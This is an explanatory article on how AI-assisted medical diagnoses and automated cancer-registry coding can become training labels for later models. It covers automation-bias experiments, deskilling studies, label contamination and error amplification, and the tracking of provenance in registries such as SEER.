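# Feedback loops when AI-assisted diagnoses become training labels for later models

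## How a diagnosis becomes a training label

Developers train diagnostic AI models on past cases, such as scanned biopsy slides or chest X-rays. They pair each case with an answer, called a label, and adjust the model until its output matches the labels. Most labels are diagnoses that doctors made during ordinary care and hospitals kept on record. A feedback loop can arise when doctors make these diagnoses with a model's help. The model's output then enters the record under the doctor's name, and developers train a later model on it as though the doctor had reached the diagnosis alone.

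The conditions for such a loop are now common. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024. The paper is about a related problem, model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy as developers train them repeatedly on earlier models' output. It is much less certain how often AI-assisted diagnoses in working hospitals become training labels for later models, and most of the numbers on the consequences come from simulations.

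### One lesion

In a hypothetical case, a dermatologist removes a dark, irregular mole, and a pathologist examines a thin slice of it under the microscope. Its appearance is between that of a nevus (a benign mole) and melanoma in situ (an early melanoma confined to the top layer of the skin). The laboratory also runs a model on the scanned slide, and the model flags it as suspicious. Without the flag, the pathologist would have leaned towards nevus, but without much confidence. Having seen the flag, and knowing the harm a missed melanoma can do, she writes "melanoma in situ".

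The archive stores the slide and the diagnosis. It doesn't record the pathologist's hesitation, and it records the AI's flag only if somebody built a field for it. Three years later, a developer trains a new model on the archive's slides and diagnoses. The model learns that lesions that look like this one are melanomas, and it gives the next such lesion a higher score. The pathologist who reads that score cannot tell that it is partly due to the old flag.

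A training example's label is the answer attached to it, here "melanoma in situ". An archive of 1,000 slides has one label per slide, perhaps 880 "nevus" and 120 "melanoma". The reference standard is the best available method for deciding what a patient has, and researchers judge a test or a model against it. Many of them call its result the "ground truth". For a skin lesion, the reference standard might be a vote among eight pathologists. If five say nevus and three say melanoma in situ, the reference diagnosis is nevus. If the panel would have voted that way on this lesion, its label differs from its reference diagnosis, and nobody who has only the archive can tell.

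### Five scores and a threshold

A diagnostic model usually produces a score, say from 0 to 100. The threshold is the score above which the model, or the clinician using it, calls a case positive. In an example with five lesions, the panel calls two of them melanomas, which the model scores 90 and 55, and three of them nevi, which the model scores 60, 40 and 20. The lesion from the story is the nevus with a score of 60.

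Sensitivity is the share of true melanomas that the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of nevi that it flags. With the threshold at 50, the model flags both melanomas, a sensitivity of 100%, and one nevus out of three, a false-positive rate of 33%. Other thresholds give other results:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 0% | 0.83 |
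| 50 | 100% | 33% | 0.83 |
| 30 | 100% | 67% | 0.83 |

The last column, the AUC (area under the curve), measures how well a model ranks cases. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen nevus. Two melanomas and three nevi make six pairs, and the melanoma has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay the same while a model moves from the top row of the table to the bottom row, going from flagging no nevi to flagging two in three.

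Unlike the panel, the archive records the nevus at 60 as a melanoma. When scored against the archive's labels at the same threshold of 50, the model flags all three recorded melanomas and neither of the two recorded nevi. Its false-positive rate drops from 33% to zero and its AUC rises to 1 without any improvement in the model, because the labels now include its own mistake.

Real archives are far larger, but the mechanism does not depend on size. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that developers usually assign a newly collected case at random to the training data or the evaluation data, so labels that a model has influenced can be used both to train its successor and to evaluate it. Some dataset builders take care to keep such labels out of the evaluation data. For *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks*,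 radiologists corrected tumour outlines that a model had drawn for 14 training patients, but two experts outlined the tumours of the 8 test patients from scratch.

A generation is one round of training, deployment, data collection and retraining. Suppose the first model learns from 10,000 labels that clinicians produced unaided, and clinicians then diagnose 2,000 new cases while seeing its scores. The second model trains on all 12,000 labels, one in six of which may have been influenced by the first model. After another 2,000 cases, the share of labels that a model may have influenced rises to 4,000 in 14,000, or 29%. Label contamination is the presence of such labels in training data. The percentage is only an upper limit on the damage, since clinicians would have made the same diagnosis without the model in most cases.

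### Why diagnosis is exposed

Medical models can learn from recorded events or from expert opinion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. The American College of Surgeons' risk calculator uses data from 1,414,006 patients to predict death and complications after surgery. Hospitals recorded whether each patient died, and a surgeon's excessive trust in the calculator does not by itself change that record. The second example, a model that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, had no such event to learn from. Its developers relied on expert opinion for both the labels and the check. They used 128,175 images that experts had graded and compared the model's results with the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists.

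Skin lesions are hard to label because a diagnosis divides a continuum into categories. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes a spectrum from benign to malignant, which one common scheme divides into five classes, and reports that diagnoses are most reproducible at the two ends. Experts disagree a great deal about lesions in the middle. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight experienced pathologists to classify 792 lesions that doctors at eight German university hospitals had suspected of being melanoma. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them. The panel finally classified 73 lesions as non-invasive melanoma, the category of the lesion in the story, and all eight pathologists agreed on 10 of those.

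The pathologists applied different thresholds to the same slides. One diagnosed invasive melanoma in 18.8% of the lesions and another in 28.9%. For non-invasive melanoma, the rates ranged from 4.7% to 18.6%. In 72 cases no diagnosis received five votes, so the most experienced pathologist decided alone. That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma most often, and classified 37 of the 72 cases as such. So even a panel of eight, a far stronger reference standard than routine care provides, relies on one person's threshold in the cases where thresholds matter most.

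Routine labels are even weaker. In 14.9% of cases, the panel's diagnosis differed from the local hospital's. Better tests might remove some of this disagreement, because the panel saw standard stained slides without the antibody stains that pathologists often add for doubtful lesions. One hospital that routinely used such stains, and required two people to agree on any melanoma, differed from the panel in only 5.7% of its cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. Haggenmüller and colleagues warn that a model trained on wrong labels learns the errors.

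Diagnostic thresholds also drift without AI. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions previously called nevi. This drift makes the AI's effect hard to isolate. If an archive's melanoma rate rises after a hospital installs a model, the cause may be the model or a drift that was already under way.

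Usually, no later event exposes a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the surgeon removes the lesion in the story with a wide margin and the patient stays well for twenty years. The lesion could have been a melanoma that was cured or a mole that was never dangerous. If a pathologist instead calls a melanoma a nevus, the mistake may come to light because the cancer may spread. The errors that do get corrected are therefore mainly missed cancers, and a label that errs towards the serious diagnosis can stay in the archive indefinitely.

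Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, a health researcher, raised this difficulty in a 2019 perspective in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote, as quoted in Health Imaging, that machine-learning diagnoses of early cancer would be more consistent than human ones but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth". In a newspaper article, they added that disagreement among pathologists is useful information, because a patient has more reason for optimism when experts disagree about an early cancer than when it is obvious to all of them. They proposed in the same article that AI be trained to recognise an intermediate category. If an archive stores only a one-word diagnosis for each lesion, the record of disagreement is lost before training begins.

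### How a model reaches later labels

The lesion in the story illustrates the most direct route, in which the model changes the recorded reading. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes this as a loop in which clinicians accept a wrong recommendation and the algorithm then learns the mistake again. The model does not affect the patient's condition, so a second, independent look at the slide could still correct the record.

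A model can also affect who gets tested, and therefore which labels exist. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) examines models that flag blood tests with predictable results so that doctors can skip them. Suppose doctors order 100 sodium tests, the model flags 60, and the doctors cancel those 60. Only the 40 results that the model did not flag as predictable reach the record, so they are a skewed sample for training or checking a model. The paper simulates this kind of deployment on Stanford hospital records from 2015 to 2020. Researchers call labels selective when they exist only for the cases an earlier decision chose for testing. If a screening model clears a mole and no one biopsies it as a result, the mole gets no pathology label. If it was a melanoma, the archive has no record of the miss and no slide that someone could re-read to find it.

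Treatment prompted by one model can make the next model's risk estimates too low, even when every label is accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients as likely to die, 40 of whom would die under ordinary care. Doctors respond with closer monitoring and earlier treatment, and 10 die. A model retrained on these outcomes would estimate a 10% risk for similar patients. If doctors relied on that estimate and returned to ordinary care, deaths would rise again. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, call this "updating away useful signals" and describe it as a consequence of tools that work. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that replacing a risk score that already guides interventions can leave the new score miscalibrated, meaning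 that its stated risks do not match how often the event happens.

Treatment can also make a wrong prediction look right. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* considers a brain-monitoring test that predicts how a patient will recover. If a prediction of poor recovery leads to care that causes a poor recovery, every false alarm looks correct, and the next version of the test will be trained on the accumulated data to repeat the error.

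### Inherited errors and growing errors

An error can pass from one model to the next without growing. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of every 100 nevi, pathologists accept the flags, and the next model, trained on the resulting labels, also flags 10 of every 100. In this case, called propagation, the error rate stays the same, but patients still have operations they did not need. In compounding, each generation adds its own errors to those it inherits, so the 10 becomes 12, then 14, then 17. This growth is called error amplification, and Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, warn that updating a model can cause it.

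Retraining on bad labels can make an error grow, but doesn't guarantee it. Many warnings about the loop go from propagation to compounding without explaining how one leads to the other. In the example of the five lesions, if each new model reproduces the archive's labels exactly, it flags the nevus at 60, as its predecessor did, but not the one at 40. For the error to grow, the boundary has to fall below 40, so that a model flags the second nevus, a pathologist accepts the flag, and the archive gains another false melanoma.

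Work outside medicine supports the distinction. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analysed systems in which a model's outputs become future training data, with experiments in image classification, visual role-labeling and language modeling. It found that retraining could amplify a bias, but it also proved upper limits on the amplification for models that stay consistently calibrated, roughly those whose outputs keep the proportions of the data they learned from. It is unclear how much of this applies to hospitals, because the paper studied model outputs that replace human annotations, whereas a pathologist can reject a model's flag, and how often she does so matters a great deal.

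The distinction also matters for monitoring. One careful comparison with an independent panel can measure an error of stable size, but if the error is growing, last year's comparison will understate it.

### Where the concern came from

Medicine had feedback loops like these before it used diagnostic software. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed patients shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which then affects whom they diagnose, so an early bias can reinforce itself. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) raised the possibility that biased model predictions would enter future training data, and noted that researchers had seen such loops in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare.

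In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) gave the warning that the first healthcare simulations took up. They imagined a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients. Doctors give those patients palliative care instead of curative treatment, the patients die, and the deaths reinforce the prediction when the system learns from them. Challen and colleagues called this a self-fulfilling prediction and expected it above all in systems that update very often or learn continuously. They classed it as a medium-term risk and offered no data for it.

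In Challen and colleagues' palliative-care example, the feedback runs through treatment. The same article describes both elements of the lesion example, but separately: busy clinicians stop considering alternatives when a usually reliable system agrees with them, and experts assign diagnoses such as pneumonia so variably that a model has no firm truth to learn. Challen and colleagues did not connect the two into a loop. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presented one of the first healthcare simulations of the problem, starting from the palliative-care example and using deaths in intensive care as labels. Numerical work on feedback loops in medicine therefore began with an outcome that hospitals can count, rather than a judgment such as a pathologist's diagnosis of a mole.

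## How AI advice changes the diagnosis a clinician records

The pathologist in the story leaned towards nevus when she read the slide, but she combined that reading with the model's flag and recorded a single diagnosis in the archive, "melanoma in situ". She would pass on all of the model's errors if she always copied it, and only the ones she would have made herself if she ignored it.

The weight on the AI, written w, describes where a clinician falls between these extremes. Suppose every lesion has a degree of abnormality from 0 to 100. Alone, the pathologist diagnoses melanoma above 60, and the model flags anything above 40. The threshold behind her recorded diagnoses is then:

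recorded threshold = (1 − w) × 60 + w × 40

When the AI flags a lesion as melanoma, the clinician's threshold for calling it one depends on w, the weight she gives the flag. The threshold stays at 60 when w is 0 and drops to 40 when w is 1. When w is 0.25, the threshold is 55, so a flagged lesion scoring 58 enters the archive as a melanoma, although she would have called it a nevus without the AI. She still records a flagged lesion scoring 50 as a nevus.

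### Estimating the weight

Measuring w takes an experiment, because an archive of assisted diagnoses has no unaided diagnoses to compare them with. The same reader judges the same cases with and without AI, and researchers count how often she switches to the AI's answer when her unaided answer differed from it. In the example, she and the model disagree on lesions between 40 and 60. If w is 0.25, she switches on those between 55 and 60. If the lesions are spread evenly across the range, these make up a quarter of the disagreements, so the switching rate equals w.

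This works only if the reader and the model rank lesions the same way and differ only in their thresholds. Disagreements also arise when one detects something the other misses, so switching rates give only a rough estimate of w.

Readers may remember cases from the first reading, so researchers usually leave a gap before the second. The gap was four weeks in *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) and six in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Readers also change their minds without any advice, so researchers have to subtract those changes to estimate the advice's effect accurately.

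Another study design gives readers advice that the researchers know is wrong. When the AI and the reader are both right, researchers can't tell whether the reader followed the advice, but a wrong answer that matches the AI's is stronger evidence that the reader did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of trainees in breast imaging, counted such matches as automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions. Some trainees would have made the same mistake without the AI, so this count overstates the AI's influence unless errors from unaided readings are subtracted.

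### Readers given wrong advice

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the very experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of error that adds a false melanoma to the archive in the mole example.

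These figures allow a rough estimate of how often radiologists copied the AI. Suppose a radiologist copies it in some share of cases and otherwise rates as she would alone. A copied rating is correct exactly when the AI's is, so the gap between her accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong equals the share she copies. That share is 60% for the inexperienced group and 37% for the very experienced one. The estimate assumes that the two sets of mammograms were equally hard. The very experienced group also had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

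In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

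Experience protected readers less when the AI missed a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. They also looked at these images slightly less intently.

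The table compares the three experiments. The middle columns compare wrong advice with right advice in the BI-RADS rows and with no advice in the other rows. The last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that no reader moved away from the AI's answer.

| Task and readers | Comparison | Wrong advice | Share moved to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS category, inexperienced | 79.7% correct | 19.8% correct | 60% |
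| BI-RADS category, moderately experienced | 81.3% correct | 24.8% correct | 57% |
| BI-RADS category, very experienced | 82.3% correct | 45.5% correct | 37% |
| False aneurysm, inexperienced | 63.3% unremarkable | 23.3% unremarkable | 63% |
| False aneurysm, moderately experienced | 60.0% unremarkable | 46.7% unremarkable | 22% |
| False aneurysm, very experienced | 63.3% unremarkable | 63.3% unremarkable | 0% |
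| Missed breast cancer, screening readers | 71% detected | 39% detected | 45% |

How much readers follow the AI depends on whether it marks a region, as well as on their experience. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the NHS readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The tool displayed any region scoring 10 or more out of 100, so a low score next to a mark may have reassured them. However, the unaided round always came first, so practice may explain part of the change. Either way, these readers followed the AI more readily when it marked nothing than when it marked a region, and a single value of w can't describe both responses.

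The source of the advice also matters. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment outside medicine in which people judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, then saw another answer. Participants switched in 33% of disagreements with an AI and 11% of disagreements with a person. The rate was 17% when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's and 32% when they presented a person's answers as an AI's, so the "AI" label evidently accounted for much of the difference.

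There is less evidence from pathology, the setting of the mole example. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology assistant that improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases, where an archive's labels are already least reliable.

### When the assisted label is better

Experiments built around wrong advice can't be used to judge whether AI assistance improves an archive of diagnoses overall. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases in the NHS readers' test set, far more often than anyone would accept in a clinic. If a model is right more often than the clinician, some reliance on it should improve the archive.

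*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such an improvement in two field experiments at a teaching hospital in China. In one, 336 medical students with no experience of reading scans judged whether lung nodules on 30 chest scans were malignant. Pathology after surgery had confirmed the 15 malignant nodules, and the 15 benign ones had not changed significantly in three years, so the correct answers did not depend on the AI. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

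Students without AI were right 68% of the time. Those who had AI only while diagnosing reached 75%, and those who had also trained with it reached 81%. If the last group labelled an archive, 19% of the labels would be wrong, compared with 32% if the students without AI labelled it.

The students who had AI only while diagnosing rejected 67% of its wrong answers, but also 23% of its right ones. Over 30 scans, that works out to nearly six errors per student from overruling the AI when it was right and fewer than two from agreeing with it when it was wrong, so most of the errors in their labels did not come from the AI.

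The remaining errors did shift, from a tendency to overcall cancer to a tendency to miss it. Based on the reported averages, students without AI called about 18 of the 30 nodules malignant, when 15 were. Students who had AI only while diagnosing called about 13 malignant, and their sensitivity was 9 percentage points lower. Their labels were more accurate overall but missed more cancers. This matters for a later model because errors in one direction shift the threshold it learns, whereas errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in training. Students who used AI in both training and diagnosis had sensitivity 5 points higher than students without AI, although the statistical evidence for that gain was weak.

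AI can also help experienced readers. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Hall (2025) reports that their AUC was 4% higher with AI, while sensitivity and specificity did not differ. They ranked the cases better but did not make measurably better yes-or-no decisions, so an archive that stores only the decisions would not record the improvement.

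There is more evidence from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen while an endoscopist inspects the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. A pathologist can check the removed tissue, so the AI's mark does not by itself decide the label. Zhou's own hospital, however, found no significant difference in a three-month trial and did not keep the system.

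### Agreement without accuracy

AI assistance can also make clinicians' readings more consistent with each other. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports broad consensus that AI scoring of how well a bowel has been cleaned reduces variation between observers. This consistency can make archived labels look more accurate than they are, because clinicians who use the same AI may repeat its errors.

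Suppose two radiologists each make the correct yes-or-no diagnosis in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. If both start copying a model that is also right 80% of the time, they agree in every case but are no more accurate, and a second opinion adds no information. A majority vote of three such radiologists would be right in about 90% of cases if they worked independently, but in only 80% if they all copied the model.

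Copying the AI's diagnosis would also hide which cases are doubtful. If all eight pathologists in the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues had copied one model, they would have agreed on every lesion, even though the lesions would have been just as hard to diagnose.

He and colleagues tested whether AI makes different people's errors more alike. They simulated committees by drawing three students at random from the same group and taking the majority answer, then compared the committees' accuracy with what it would be if the students' errors were independent. Without AI, the committees were right 70% of the time instead of the expected 76%, a loss of 6 percentage points from shared errors. With AI available during diagnosis, the loss fell to 2 points, and the committees were right 83% of the time, or 89% if the students had also trained with AI. When students trained with AI but diagnosed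 without it, individual accuracy rose, but the loss from shared errors increased slightly, to 7 points.

For each error a student made in the same experiment, He and colleagues also counted how many others in the group of 84 had made it too. The average fell from 47 without AI to 26 with AI during diagnosis. Such a count falls whenever people make fewer errors, even if the errors are just as alike. But the errors also became less concentrated on the same scans. If they had been spread evenly across the scans, the counts would have been about 27 without AI and 21 with it, so the excess over an even spread shrank from about 20 to 5.

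He and colleagues suggest that working with AI helped students refine their own rules for diagnosis, though the experiment did not test this explanation. It compared students' errors with one another's, but the feedback loop depends on whether students' errors match the AI's. On the five scans that the AI got wrong, about a third of the assisted answers repeated its mistake. Some of those students would have made the same mistake without the AI, so copying explains at most about a third of the assisted answers on those scans.

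### When the clinician's own judgement moves

So far, w has applied to a clinician whose own threshold stays at 60 while the AI pulls her recorded diagnoses away from it, but that threshold may also move. If months of working with the model lower it to 50, her diagnoses will reflect the model even when the AI is off.

Glickman and Sharot observed a shift of this kind in the faces experiment. Half of the arrays were more sad than happy, but the first 50 participants classified 53% as sad. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% as sad. New participants then worked with this network over 300 trials, giving their own answer on each trial before seeing the network's. They classified 49.9% as sad in their baseline trials and 61.4% in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such shift.

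The experiment covers much of a feedback loop, from human labels to a model and back to human judgement, but the researchers did not retrain the network on the shifted answers. The task was also far from medicine, with images shown only briefly and no patient. The experiment shows that people can absorb a model's bias into judgements they make before seeing its advice, but it does not show whether a pathologist's idea of melanoma would shift, or for how long.

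The same process can improve judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The benefit was larger in the second experiment by He and colleagues, which had 240 students. Those who had AI for the first 15 scans then got 88% of the next 15 right without it, compared with 78% for students who never had AI. Both experiments were short, and neither shows whether the improvement lasts.

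The most discussed evidence of changes in routine practice comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced AI for only some examinations. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

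The study was observational, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the second period, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

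With AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before its introduction. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that using AI had weakened the endoscopists' unaided performance. Trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones done by endoscopists whom AI has already affected.

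A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced endoscopists, that share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced endoscopists, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the share after removal did not differ significantly from the share before AI. Some of the inexperienced group performed few examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect.

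The two studies do not contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after endoscopists stop using AI. Testing that idea would require following the same endoscopists through both situations, which neither study did.

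Both studies also measured how often endoscopists find a growth, not where they draw the line between one diagnosis and another, so they provide little evidence about drifting thresholds in pathology. They are more relevant to the idea of collecting independent labels by switching the AI off on certain days. If the Polish result reflects a real effect of AI, endoscopists who had been using it would miss some adenomas on those days that they would otherwise have found, and those adenomas would be missing from the labels.

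## How AI-influenced diagnoses enter registries and archives

After the pathologist records "melanoma in situ", the diagnosis may pass through several databases before a developer trains a model on it. People or software keep only the details needed at each step. Software also makes some decisions, such as whether a report concerns cancer and which code fits the diagnosis. A label can therefore depend on AI even if the pathologist didn't use it.

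Most of the evidence on this stage comes from working cancer registries, not simulations, but it concerns software that sorts and codes written reports rather than software that reads slides or scans.

### From report to training set

A cancer registry counts the cancers that doctors diagnose in its area. CDC's *Natural Language Processing for Cancer Surveillance*, an overview by the US public health agency, describes how registrars read medical and laboratory reports to find cancers, then enter the details as standard codes. For the mole, the codes would give the site (skin), the histology, or cell type (melanoma), the side of the body, and the behaviour (in situ rather than invasive). Registrars then merge their information on each tumour into a single entry. Researchers may request an extract of these entries, and a developer can pair the codes with slides or report texts to make a training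 set.

The table follows the mole through a typical chain.

| Step | What remains of the diagnosis | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| The pathologist signs a report | A description and "melanoma in situ" | The AI's flag and her first impression |
| A registrar or a model codes the report | Site, histology, side and behaviour | The wording, including any doubts |
| The registry merges its reports | One entry for the tumour | Differences between the reports |
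| A researcher receives an extract | The fields the researcher asked for | Logs of what the software did |
| A developer builds a training set | One label per slide or report | Everything else |

If AI influenced the diagnosis itself, the evidence of that is usually lost at the first step, because the registry receives only the signed report from the pathologist. If the pathologist doesn't mention the AI's flag in the report, the registry can't recover it by keeping better records. The laboratory's software may have logged the AI's score, but someone would have to link that log to the registry entry years later.

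If AI only coded the report, the registry ran the software itself and can log that it did. That information tends to get lost later, when data are extracted with the codes but without the log. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration*, call for registries to document provenance, meaning how each piece of data came about. *Hybrid Lexical–Semantic AI Architecture for Automated Cancer Registry Coding*, on veterinary registries, suggests keeping the original wording, the model version and any human correction.

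### Automated coding in US registries

The National Cancer Institute runs the Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results (SEER) program, whose registries cover about 48% of the US population. The institute and the Department of Energy have developed models that read pathology reports and assign codes. Registries in Georgia, Utah and Louisiana began using one of these models between May and August 2021, and it later became the default in SEER's data system.

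The National Cancer Institute's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023) describes how a model and registrars code incoming reports. The model first predicts the tumour's site, histology, side and behaviour. If its confidence is high enough on all four, the system files the codes automatically and sends 10% of these reports to a quality check. Otherwise, the report is coded by a registrar, who can see the model's top two predictions.

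Published figures for the share of reports coded automatically range from 17.5% to about 32%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helped develop the model, gave 17.5% when 12 SEER registries were using it. By 2024, 22 registries were using it, and a National Cancer Institute presentation that year gave 23–27%, with a stated accuracy above 98% and a target of 50% by the end of the year. Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, gave 23–27% on one slide and about 32%, or some 270,000 reports, on another. It is unclear whether the registries reached 50%, so the best available estimate is between a quarter and a third, from 2024.

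If "above 98%" means fewer than 2% of the automatically coded reports contain a mistake, up to 5,400 of 270,000 reports would have one. Checking 10% of the reports would cover about 540 of those and leave nearly 4,900 in the database. Other documents may reveal some of these mistakes, because a SEER entry combines about 3.6 records on average.

The registries also supply training data for later versions of the model. At the workshop where the National Cancer Institute presented the procedure, a participant asked whether registrars' manual reviews feed back into the model. The answer was that registries send training packages twice a year and that this is "not an automated feedback loop". A manual process can still create a feedback loop if some of the labels in the packages reflect the earlier model's output.

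It is hard to tell how many AI-influenced diagnoses enter registries. According to Hanson, the model learned from 2.5 million reports dated 1999 to 2023, so roughly the last two years overlap with automatic coding. She describes the training labels as a manually annotated gold standard for each case. That description would fit a label from a registrar who had read every document and ignored the model, but also one from a registrar who had accepted the model's first suggestion, which in the terms used for clinicians means giving the AI a weight of 1.

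Rare cancers are probably the most vulnerable to this feedback loop. Hanson reports the model's F1 score, which falls when the model misses a category or assigns it wrongly. For histology, the score was 79 out of 100 when every report counted equally but 33 when every cell type counted equally, so the model performs much worse on rare types. Under the confidence rule, registrars should see many of these reports, but the model's suggestions will often be wrong. The training data also contains few other examples of a rare cancer to outweigh a bad label.

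Pressure to publish faster may leave less time for corrections. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research helps cut cancer pathology reporting time* credits the software with helping to cut the delay between diagnosis and reporting from 22 months to 14, and gives two months as the next goal. Ding and colleagues note that a pilot with a two-month delay produced cancer rates comparable to those from the usual 22-month process, but warn that relying on early submissions alone would limit validation. Comparable rates do not show that the individual labels used to train models are correct, because a national rate can be right even if many of those labels are wrong.

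SEER already separates human from computer-derived information in at least one area. The National Cancer Institute's *SEER Required Data Items* for February 2026 submissions includes a separate field for Hispanic origin derived by an algorithm. It is unclear whether tumour codes carry a similar mark when they leave the registry.

*Automated data collection in cancer care*, a survey of registries in the UK and Europe, describes coding software that commonly follows fixed rules rather than learning from data. Such software can repeat the same mistake for years, but it can't learn new ones from the archive it helps fill.

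### A model trained behind another model's filter

At the Kentucky Cancer Registry, one model's decisions have already shaped another model's training data. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in enough detail to trace the labels from one model to the next. The models decide whether a pathology report is "reportable", meaning that it contains a finding the registry must record, but they don't diagnose patients.

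Until November 2023, an outside supplier's software screened reports before they reached Kentucky's cancer registry. It withheld every report it classified as non-reportable, and the registry could not see how the software applied its criteria. The registry therefore has no copies of those reports and cannot check them for missed cancers.

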